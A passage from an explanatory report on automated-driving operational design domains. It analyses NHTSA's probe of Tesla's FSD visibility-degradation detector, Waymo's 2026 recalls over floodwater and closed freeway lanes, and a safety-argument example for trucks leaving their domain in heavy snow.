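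A correct map does not help if the car looks up the wrong section. Suppose a freeway and a parallel service road are 20 metres apart, and the car's sideways position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. A car on the service road would appear closer to the freeway about 2.3% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3 metres, this falls to about 0.04%. Where a freeway runs directly above a street, sideways position cannot distinguish them, and the car has to use its height or a record of whether it took a ramp. Repeated checks may not help because nearby buildings can disturb the satellite signal in the same way for minutes.

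Despite these gaps, a map is better than a camera for identifying road type. A road's access control usually takes years to change, so a survey stays useful for a long time. Engineers can also list every allowed road section and inspect each one before release, and a map is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a camera.

In an invented example, drivers make 10,000 requests to activate a system designed for freeways in fair weather. Of these, 8,800 are inside the ODD, 1,000 come from other roads in fair weather, and 200 come from freeways in bad weather. Without a gate, 12% of activations are outside the ODD. Suppose a map-based gate admits every valid request and wrongly admits 0.5% of those from other roads. It lets through 5 of those 1,000 requests, along with all 200 made in bad weather, because the map cannot detect weather. The share of activations outside the ODD falls to 2.3%.

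Adding a weather classifier that admits 95% of fair-weather scenes and 2% of bad-weather scenes would leave about 4 activations in bad weather and 5 on the wrong roads, together about 0.1% of some 8,370 activations. The classifier alone would admit about 950 of the 1,000 requests from the wrong roads, because the weather there was fair.

Limiting Autopilot to mapped roads also denies drivers assistance on suitable roads that the manufacturer has not mapped. If attentive drivers are safer on those roads with Autopilot than without it, the restriction could cause crashes as well as prevent them. Finding out would require crash rates by road type for comparable drivers with and without the system, which neither the NTSB's two investigations nor NHTSA's crash counts provide.

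## Tesla's detector of degraded camera visibility

Tesla gave its cars software to check whether their cameras had a usable view, though it did not make them check whether a road suited Autopilot. NHTSA calls this software the "degradation detection system". It matters most for Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a Level 2 driver assistance system, and which also steers on city streets.

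Since October 2024 NHTSA has been investigating whether the detector recognises poor visibility and warns drivers in time. The FSD crashes are more direct evidence about detector errors than the two Florida Autopilot crashes, because only the FSD cars had a detector.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the investigation, describes four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars.

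The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. According to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane just after 5 p.m. Two people got out of their Toyota 4Runner to direct traffic, and a Tesla Model Y hit the parked 4Runner and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman. Arizona's Department of Public Safety said the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes, and the driver was not charged. Carscoops reports that video from the car shows direct sunlight obscuring the road.

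In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. This is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*. NHTSA's opening document for this phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA also plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

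In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the alleged defect was FSD's failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. It is now more specifically the detector's failure to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. "Reduced visibility" means conditions that the car cannot clear for itself, so it generally excludes darkness that headlights can light and rain that wipers can clear.

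### Why these are missed exits

In the crashes that prompted the investigation, FSD was already on when the car entered the glare, fog or dust. Visibility may have been good when FSD was activated, so even a perfect check at that moment could have allowed it to start. The detector had to notice the change during the drive, or it would miss the car's exit from the operational design domain. A car can round a bend into low sun within a second or two, which gives the detector much less time to respond than when snow slowly thickens.

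This classification assumes that severe glare, fog and dust lie outside FSD's ODD, but Tesla has publicly suggested otherwise. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement matches the system's capabilities. Treating these conditions as outside the ODD is still reasonable, because a detector that tells the driver FSD is degraded makes little sense if FSD works equally well in all conditions.

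The driver is responsible for keeping FSD inside its ODD, but NHTSA suspected in 2024 that drivers in these crashes may not have known that. Even a driver who knows may not be able to tell when the cameras can't see the road. The road can look clear through the windscreen while sunlight is blinding a camera mounted a little higher, so the driver depends on the detector's warning.

A robotaxi has no driver to receive the warning. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA asked whether Tesla would treat a ride that begins in poor visibility differently from one that encounters it on the way. The first case concerns whether to activate the automation, and the second whether the system might fail to detect that the car has left the ODD. NHTSA also asked which elements of the ODD the robotaxi's software monitors, which ones only staff monitor, and what the car does when it leaves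 the ODD. Tesla's answers to a follow-up email are entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

### Failure to detect and late warning

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase, adds that Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of the same kind, and that in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

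NHTSA has not published how many crashes involved an undetected condition and how many involved a late warning. The two problems need different fixes. If the detector misses airborne dust entirely, Tesla may need more examples of dust, a different threshold or another sensor. If it detects the dust but takes five seconds, Tesla may be able to shorten the confirmation period. A driver can also overlook a warning that comes in time. NHTSA asked Tesla about each step separately.

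| Step | Possible failure | Information NHTSA requested |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising reduced visibility | The detector misses it or takes too long | Conditions the system cannot recognise; time from when the obscuring condition comes into view to recognition |
| Warning the driver | No alert, a late alert or one that is easy to miss | Time from detection to alert; form of the alert; whether the driver can dismiss it |
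| Deciding whether to stay on | FSD continues when it should hand over | Conditions in which FSD stays engaged or disengages; time taken to decide |
| Handing over | The driver has too little time | Time from alert to disengagement; any braking or steering by the car |

The detector may have little time to alert the driver. In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) when sunlight blinds its cameras, 200 metres before a stopped vehicle. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 60 metres, so the driver must start braking within 140 metres, or 4.8 seconds. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, the detector has 2.3 seconds to recognise the glare and issue the alert. The ten-second average in the Synthia experiment would be far too slow, since the car would reach the stopped vehicle in less than seven seconds.

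A test that only checks whether the detector eventually recognised each condition would not reveal this problem, because an alert half a second before impact would count as a success even though it came too late for any driver to react. NHTSA therefore requested, for each crash, the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, along with the number and type of alerts. One type is "non-driver facing", which means that the system records the alert without showing it to the driver.

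In a 2024 update, Tesla also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing its chime. A silent alert annoys drivers less when it is needless, but a driver who is looking away may not notice it. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had made the change and whether it had studied the effect on drivers' responses. The public documents do not link the change to any particular crash.

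### What is public about how it works

Tesla developed the detector in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar and relying on cameras alone, and installed it in new and existing cars through a software update. How the detector works is mostly secret. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that publishing the company's first response to NHTSA would help competitors, because the response explains FSD's capabilities in reduced visibility, and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear Tesla's brand.

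The best clues about the detector are in NHTSA's questions. Its July 2026 letter names two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA asked for the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets, and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the classification threshold, the counts of correct and incorrect results, and ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe.

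These questions would fit a trained classifier, but they do not establish that Tesla uses one. NHTSA separately asked Tesla to describe the "software logic and/or algorithms" that detect and classify degraded visibility. The detector could be a neural network similar to NVIDIA's camera-blindness designs, a set of hand-written rules about brightness and contrast, or a combination of the two.

If Tesla supplied the requested counts, NHTSA could calculate how often the detector misses each condition at the chosen threshold. It could also check whether the detector performs poorly in a particular condition, such as dust, despite a good average.

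NHTSA also asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause in reduced visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of missed detections. For a visibility alarm, a false positive would be a needless alert, which is a false negative in detecting the ODD. Reducing needless alerts can increase the number of missed exits from the ODD.

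Needless braking may be less harmful than failing to detect poor visibility. The day NHTSA sent the letter, it also closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If slowdowns caused by false visibility alarms are similarly low-risk, Tesla can justify a more sensitive detector, as long as false alarms are not so frequent that drivers ignore them.

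### One set of cameras for driving and checking

Glare can hide a stopped car by turning that part of the camera image white. The driving software then has no outline to detect, and the visibility detector has to infer from the same image that information is missing. Thin dust is even harder to detect, because it can hide a distant vehicle while leaving nearby lane markings sharp. Both systems may then classify the image as a clear view of an empty road.

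The detector and the driving software are therefore likely to fail together, and even a moderate correlation makes joint failure far more common than if they failed independently. The crashes in which FSD also missed or lost track of the vehicle ahead fit this explanation, but they aren't enough to estimate the correlation, because investigators mostly hear about cases in which the driving software failed too.

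Glare also affected the driver's eyes in the Arizona crash. In Rev's transcript of a call with investors, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk compared the car's cameras and neural networks to human eyes and brains and expected "the same strengths and weaknesses". If that is right, low sun can impair the driving software, the detector and the supervising driver at once. An unassisted driver might also have hit the 4Runner, so FSD may not have made the outcome worse. But the crash shows that Tesla cannot count on the driver as an independent backup in glare.

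Radar would help because sunlight does not blind it and its radio waves pass through most fog and dust. It can detect a vehicle that the cameras miss, which also reveals that the cameras missed it. A detector could treat repeated disagreement between the radar and the cameras as evidence of a degraded camera.

In messages that Electrek published, Musk wrote that radar "actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. The argument has some merit, because software that acts on a false radar echo may brake unnecessarily, and software that learns to disregard radar gains little from it. Tesla's cars still used radar at the time of the two Florida crashes, and neither car involved reacted to the truck. But in the same messages Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and justified leaving it out by saying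 that no such radar existed. Electrek replied that suitable radars did exist.

Tesla has given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and requested the related communications and test records. The document's content is not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it shows radar detecting things that cameras miss.

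The answer to another of NHTSA's requests could be more informative. The agency asked how far away each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Suppose the cameras detect a stopped car at 250 metres in clear air but at only 60 metres in glare. A Tesla travelling at 65 mph needs all of those 60 metres to brake, so it would have to slow down before its cameras could detect the stopped car.

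Besides radar, a car could use the sun's position as an independent check. It can calculate the sun's height and direction from its clock, position and heading, and predict when it will be driving into low sun. At the time of the Arizona crash, this calculation would have placed the sun close to the horizon. It cannot account for clouds or predict fog and dust, so it would cover only some of the nine crashes.

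### Tesla's updates and claims

Tesla began developing an updated detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. "Affected" could mean an earlier warning that still came too late, so three is an upper limit on the number the update would have prevented.

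The result is also weak evidence of how well the update works elsewhere. NHTSA records that Tesla made updates in response to known crashes, so its engineers may have designed this one with some of the nine crashes in mind. Even if the nine were a random sample, three successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7.5% to 70% for the true share. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated version. In March 2026 the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

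According to NHTSA, Tesla also claimed on its April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term appears to mean that the software uses the camera sensor's raw readings of light instead of a processed picture. This could preserve details that processing would turn white, but it cannot restore them if the light has saturated the sensor. It also does not let a camera see through fog or dust.

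Such a change can also cause the detector to make errors. If Tesla set the detector's threshold using processed images, the same threshold may be wrong for raw readings. NHTSA asked whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds when it introduced photon counting, which hardware and software versions use it, and whether it would have helped in each crash.

Tesla's other changes are hard to evaluate. Its release notes for FSD version 13.2.1, from December 2024, mention improved camera cleaning to deal with obstructions. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, the company says it has also changed cameras on older vehicles and is working with regulators. Because of the settlement, no jury will examine the detector's role in that crash. An AI-written article by 试驾备忘录 (2026), *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, reports that version 15, released in November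 2026, adjusts the car's speed control in bad weather. Slower driving would leave more time to react when the detector triggers late, but Tesla has published no test of the effect on crashes.

### What nine crashes can and cannot measure

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are not enough to calculate the detector's error rate, which requires knowing how many times cars encountered dangerous glare, fog or dust with FSD on, and how often the detector recognised it. For example, if cars encountered such conditions 10,000 times, there would be nine crashes if the detector missed 1% of them and 9% of those misses ended in a crash, but also if it missed 90% and 0.1% of those misses did.

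The crash reports are also a selective sample of the detector's performance, because they include few of its successes and only its most harmful errors. If the detector warns in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report. If it misses the glare but the road ahead is empty, nobody reports that either.

Some relevant crashes may also be missing. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Police may also record that the sun was in a driver's eyes without asking whether the car's software detected the glare.

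Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the Arizona crash seven months after it happened. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) identified numerous Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crash, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. A recent fall in reported crashes could therefore reflect late reporting instead of a better detector.

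NHTSA requested monthly mileage for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving from July 2024 onwards, which would allow a comparison of crashes per mile. But the mileage categories do not separate clear weather from fog or glare. If drivers tend to switch FSD off when visibility falls, using total FSD mileage to estimate its use in fog or glare would overstate that use and make the crash rate in those conditions look too low.

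Tesla's replies were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document, the individual crashes and the changes to reduce false braking. The August deadline still applied to the requests about the detector's algorithms, datasets and thresholds. By early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have published Tesla's answers, closed the investigation or announced a recall over the detector.

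## Waymo's robotaxis on flooded roads and in closed freeway zones

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so the software has to recognise a dangerous road and decide how to respond. In 2026 Waymo filed three recalls after its cars drove on despite floodwater or entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo describes the first two in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the third.

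| Recall | Systems | Reported events | Problem | Measure until a final fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | One, on 20 April | Car detected floodwater, slowed and went on | Tighter weather rules and changed maps |
| June | 3,871 | 13, from 11 April to 18 May | Cars failed to recognise construction zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards | No driverless freeway trips |
| November | 4,488 | 11, from 1 October to 9 November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips |

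### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down but kept going. Waymo's filing describes the stretch as untraversable, so the detection was correct, and a test of the detector alone would have counted it as a success. The car still ended up where it was unsafe to drive because it responded wrongly to what it had detected.

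Waymo gave no cause in the filing, but it limited the defect to higher-speed roads. Comparing the harms of the two possible errors, as for the imaginary car's gate, could explain why speed matters. If entering untraversable water on a slow road is 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is untraversable exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. On a faster road, a stationary car is more likely to be hit from behind. If that makes entering the water only five times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. At a probability of 10%, the car would therefore stop on the slow road but continue on the fast one.

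Slowing down is a reasonable compromise while the car is uncertain. It gives the sensors more time, and a car's braking distance at 20 mph is a quarter of what it is at 40. But slowing down only helps if the car stops when the water turns out to be deep.

In two other Waymo recalls, cars began the right response and then abandoned it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing. The other recall, in November 2026, came after a car was following a police officer's directions and something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car therefore has to keep acting on a correct detection until the reason for it has ended,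 even if it can no longer see the bus or the officer.

### Missed signs and crossed cone lines

The June recall covers two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo reported that these cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

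Better recognition would not help when the software recognises a closure but gives too low a priority to avoiding it. If the software fails to recognise 1% of closures and plans a path into 1% of those it does recognise, cars will enter about 2% of closures. Perfect recognition would only halve that figure.

The two causes can also combine. The software that plans a car's path often compares the expected harm of several options. If it gives the cones only a 30% probability of marking a closure, it may count only 30% of the harm of entering. Crossing the cones could then seem less harmful than braking hard behind a queue. Koopman suggests in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the cars may have been getting around backed-up traffic. A passenger in one of the cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the lanes had been merging just beforehand.

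Forbidding the software to cross any line of cones would remove the wrong priority, but it would sometimes be dangerous. A car may have to cross cones to avoid a crash, or because a worker waves it through.

Waymo's June remedy addressed both causes. The updated software recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. A car now also slows down and responds better to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. These two safeguards depend on that detection, so they may not activate if the car entered the zone because it did not recognise the cones.

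### Recurrence after the fix

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. According to the November filing, its cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo then released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

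The reports of the November filing mention no entries between 25 June and 1 October. Even if there were none, those 98 days were weak evidence that the June fix had worked. If entries happen independently at a constant rate, 98 days without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to one every 33 days, or about 11 a year.

The quiet summer also suggests that something changed in the autumn. At the October rate of eight entries in 37 days, there would have been about 21 over the summer. In the autumn, Waymo's cars may have driven more on freeways or met different kinds of roadworks, or Waymo may have released software that weakened the fix. The cars may also have differed, and a fix tested on one generation may not work on another. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, because the others could not yet operate on freeways without a driver. The November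 recall also covers the sixth generation.

It is less certain that the 6 November update failed. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, a date given by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Rivers dates the last three entries in the recall documents to 9 November. These may be separate events, but if they are the same event and the DMV's date is correct, the update had not yet been released. In either case, the October entries came after the June remedy.

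The recurrence shows that Waymo's validation did not establish that the cars would stay out of closed lanes. A team can easily test a fix on the closures that prompted it, by replaying the Phoenix signs and Bay Area cones until the software handles them, but the next closure may have different signs, wider gaps between cones, or a police car instead of signs or cones. The recurrence alone can't show whether the June software was better than the old version, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed before and after the update.

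A more informative test would use closures the developers had not seen while making the fix, and would count a success only if the car stayed out. By the calculation used for the imaginary carmaker's trials, Waymo would need 2,995 independent closures with no car entering any of them to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000.

In June, Koopman already doubted Waymo's validation. Koopman wrote that Waymo responded to each of three problems (floods, school buses and construction zones) with a quick fix and kept operating, but more incidents followed. Koopman also asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made such fixes harder. In such a system, one network learns to turn sensor data into driving, so engineers may not have a separate zone detector to correct and test.

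The school bus recall is a partial parallel. When Waymo filed it in December 2025, every affected vehicle already had the updated software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had deployed it. The update clearly did not end the violations, but they did not necessarily become more frequent, since the period after the update may have been longer and the fleet was growing.

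### Withdrawing roads by rule

Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive until each final fix was ready. After the flood, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places where a higher-speed road was more likely to flood, and applied them to the whole fleet the same day. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo, treats these measures as interim and requires the company to amend its filing with a full remedy.

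The weather rule reduces how often the cars encounter flooded roads but does not improve how they respond when they do. Suppose the rule prevents 90% of encounters and a better response keeps the cars out of the water in 90% of the rest. Together they would leave 1% of the original risk. The rule alone would leave 10%, including the risk from burst pipes and unforecast storms.

Waymo tried both narrow and broad rules for freeways. After the Phoenix events, it restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". Within a month, its robotaxis entered closed freeway zones in the Bay Area. The June remedy included new software and, again, operational changes to identify planned construction zones.

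Like any map-based limit, these rules don't cover roadworks that nobody has reported. Koopman concludes that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice". Excluding freeways altogether is much more reliable, because the car can recognise a freeway from a map alone, without having to detect cones.

California imposed that broader rule on 11 November. The DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. The spokesperson said the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Besides the Route 101 entries, the DMV cited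 a car that seemed to try to bypass a traffic break, in which police cars slow all lanes together.

Waymo then stopped all freeway trips. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Such a ban is easy to enforce, but good evidence for lifting it is hard to gather because driverless cars kept off freeways gain no experience of freeway closures. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo is still testing there with trained specialists at the wheel. If a specialist brakes before the cones, the car doesn't enter the closed lane, but Waymo can still compare that lane with the path its software had planned.

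The DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no date for a decision. A report of improved detector accuracy alone would not be enough. Requiring both detection and response is sensible, because Waymo itself named failures of each.

### Inside or outside the domain

Waymo's May and June filings do not use the term "operational design domain", but the May filing refers to an "approved scope of operation", which has much the same purpose. After the flood, Waymo excluded weather conditions and places with a higher risk of flooding from this scope, but did not exclude floods themselves. A car that meets a flood in permitted weather is therefore still within the scope as it approaches, and has to deal with the water.

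It is less clear whether Waymo treats construction zones as outside the ODD. Using software to recognise a zone, give it priority and slow down inside it suggests that the car must handle roadworks, but the measures against entering planned zones suggest that these are outside the ODD. In the original filing of 17 June, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that new vehicles operate under the "latest scope of operation". The 2 July version changed this to "latest software release". The change may reflect a shift from restricting the cars to correcting them, or the new phrase may only be standard wording for the form.

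Roadworks and closed lanes need different treatment. A car can often pass roadworks safely in a lane that is still open, so an ODD that excluded all freeway construction would rule out many ordinary trips. A closed lane is a clearer limit, but it may be only a metre to the car's side. The car can leave its ODD by steering into it, even though the weather, the light and the road have not changed. A gate that checks only whether conditions permit automation would miss this, so the planning software also has to choose only paths that stay inside the ODD.

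Whether closed freeway lanes count as part of the ODD affects what Waymo has to demonstrate. If they are outside it, a car that enters one because it fails to recognize the closure has failed to detect that it was leaving the ODD, and Waymo has to show that its cars stay out or stop safely. If they are inside it, the same entry is an ordinary driving error, and Waymo needs evidence that its cars can drive safely among workers and machinery. An unclear scope would let the company leave both kinds of evidence incomplete.

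The classification may also affect who has to approve a change. The California DMV requires a company to have an approved permit before it deploys automated vehicles, and has a separate application for amending the permit's operational parameters. Adding a type of road or weather could require such an amendment, while an update to how a car handles cones might look like routine software work. The classification did not affect whether Waymo recalled the cars, since the company reported both problems as safety defects.

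### One software version in thousands of cars

Twelve of the 13 events in the June filing happened on two days. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake whenever they meet the same closure, whereas human drivers vary more. If 20 vehicles approach each of 100 closures, and human drivers independently enter 1% of the time, they make about 20 entries, spread over many closures. If a robotaxi fleet's software fails every time at one closure and never at the other 99, the fleet also makes 20 entries, but the workers at that one site face all 20 cars.

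Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated", according to Potter. They may be few compared with all of Waymo's trips, but the groups of five and seven suggest they were not independent. It is unclear from the filing whether the cars in each group drove into the same zone.

Clustering also makes the rate harder to estimate. If the 13 events were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over the same period would be about 7 to 22. If we should instead count days with a confusing closure, there were only three, and the interval for the expected number of such days is about 0.6 to 9.

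An advantage of a shared software version is that Waymo can learn from one car's mistake and restrict all the others within hours, as it did after the flood. It was slower in Phoenix, where its review committee first met on 20 April, nine days after the first car entered a closed zone and one day after five more did. Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have investigated and halted operations after the first event. Stopping the whole freeway service for one unexplained entry would be expensive, but Waymo could temporarily close the affected ramp to its fleet at little cost.

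### Without a driver as backup

A driver supervising a Tesla may be able to brake when the automation misreads the road. Waymo's passengers don't supervise the car, so when Waymo argues that its cars are safe, it cannot assume that somebody inside will correct a missed closure. The June remedy gave remote staff more ability to help once a car has entered a freeway construction zone, but they can help only after the error, and only if the car or a person detects it.

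The car can also stop by itself, but stopping before the cones may leave it in a live freeway lane, and stopping beyond them may leave it in the path of construction vehicles. A minimal risk manoeuvre therefore requires the car to identify the closure almost as accurately as normal driving does, so a detector error can affect this fallback too.

Police have had to intervene from outside the cars. Potter reports that video of the traffic break on Interstate 280 showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. In May, police chased another Waymo through a construction zone with a couple on board, according to Wilkins. These interventions put officers at risk, which tests of detectors don't measure.

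### Waymo's safety record and the rate of entries

None of the 13 closed-lane entries in April and May led to a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and Rivers reports the same for the 11 in the autumn. According to Potter, Waymo also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles. These figures are relevant to the safety of the service as a whole, but they barely measure the danger in a closed lane.

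Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers on average and still be very dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have five. If one mile in 100,000 were in a closed lane, and the crash rate there were 1,000 times the human average, closed lanes would add one crash. Waymo's cars would then have 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, instead of 95% fewer.

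Entries per mile are also a misleading measure of how well a car detects freeway closures. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles over a period that began in 2023, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but that total is not limited to freeways. Even freeway miles would be the wrong denominator, because they don't show how many closures the cars met. For example, if cars drove a million freeway miles, met 700 closures and entered seven, they would have entered one closure per 143,000 miles, but 1% of the closures they met.

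The safety record is more useful for judging the harm a ban could do. If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes held on freeways, human drivers would have more than five times Waymo's risk of an injury crash per mile, so passengers who switched to ordinary taxis would be in more danger. Neither Waymo's average nor the absence of injuries so far shows how this added risk compares with the danger to road workers on foot in lanes they have closed for their own protection.

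## A safety argument for leaving the domain in heavy snowfall, and the rules behind it

In Waymo's recalls, one car detected floodwater and drove on, while others did not recognise that a lane was closed. A safety argument treats detecting a condition and responding to it as separate claims, so a developer has to support each one before selling the vehicle. The argument is a tree with a broad claim at the top, for example that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence such as a test report. If a test report turns out to be wrong, engineers can trace which claims depended on it.

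*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) presents a small tree of this kind for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The example shows how to develop an argument and is not evidence that any real truck is safe.

### The claims about a truck in snow

The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Loba and colleagues regard exits as inevitable, because developers cannot foresee everything a truck may meet on an open road. The top claim rests on three others:

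- The truck correctly classifies the attributes of its ODD, here the type of road and the snowfall.
- It correctly compares them with the permitted conditions and recognises an exit.
- Once it has recognised an exit, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Suppose the truck classifies 95% of heavy snowfalls correctly, then makes the right comparison 99.9% of the time and carries out the manoeuvre 98% of the time. It responds to 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.98, or about 93%, of heavy snowfalls. Carrying out the manoeuvre every time would raise this only to about 95%.

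The claims need different evidence. The table gives a plausible failure and suitable evidence for each, and what Loba and colleagues provide.

| Claim | Possible failure in heavy snow | Evidence it needs | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The detector takes heavy snow for light snow | Miss rate over many separate snowfalls of known intensity, by day and night | A claim about snowfall, with no evidence named |
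| Comparison | The software applies the wrong limit or ignores a missing value | Proof or systematic tests of the rule, including borderline and missing values | A place for evidence, without its content |
| Response | The truck recognises the exit and drives on | Timed trials of the whole sequence, from the start of the exit to standstill | A place for evidence, without its content |

The comparison is the easiest claim to support, because a solver can check it mechanically, as it did for the parking assistant. The snowfall claim is much harder to support, and it is the one for which Loba and colleagues give no evidence. Developers also have to define "heavy" before anyone can test the claim. If they define it as snow that cuts visibility below 500 metres, the detector has to tell 450 metres from 550, and testing it on blizzards would show little about whether it can.

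The general template that Loba and colleagues started from lacked the response claim. They added it for the trucks and took its absence as a sign that the template needed correcting. With the original version, a developer could have argued that a vehicle leaves its ODD safely without showing that it responds to the exit. Waymo's car in the flood lacked such a response.

Even the extended tree lacks a claim that the manoeuvre is safe in the snow that triggers it. It covers only whether the manoeuvre happens. The truck has to stop while it is outside its ODD, with sensors that the snow may have degraded. A truck travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 2.5 m/s² on packed snow needs about 99 metres to stop. If its sensors can detect a stationary vehicle only within 60 metres, it may hit one during the manoeuvre. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Simão Ferreira and Fallahi,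 2026) cites research in which safety after a fault depended on when the manoeuvre happened and how the vehicle stopped. It also describes monitors that recognise an approaching limit and restrict the vehicle's functions early. A truck with such a monitor could slow down while the snow was still moderate.

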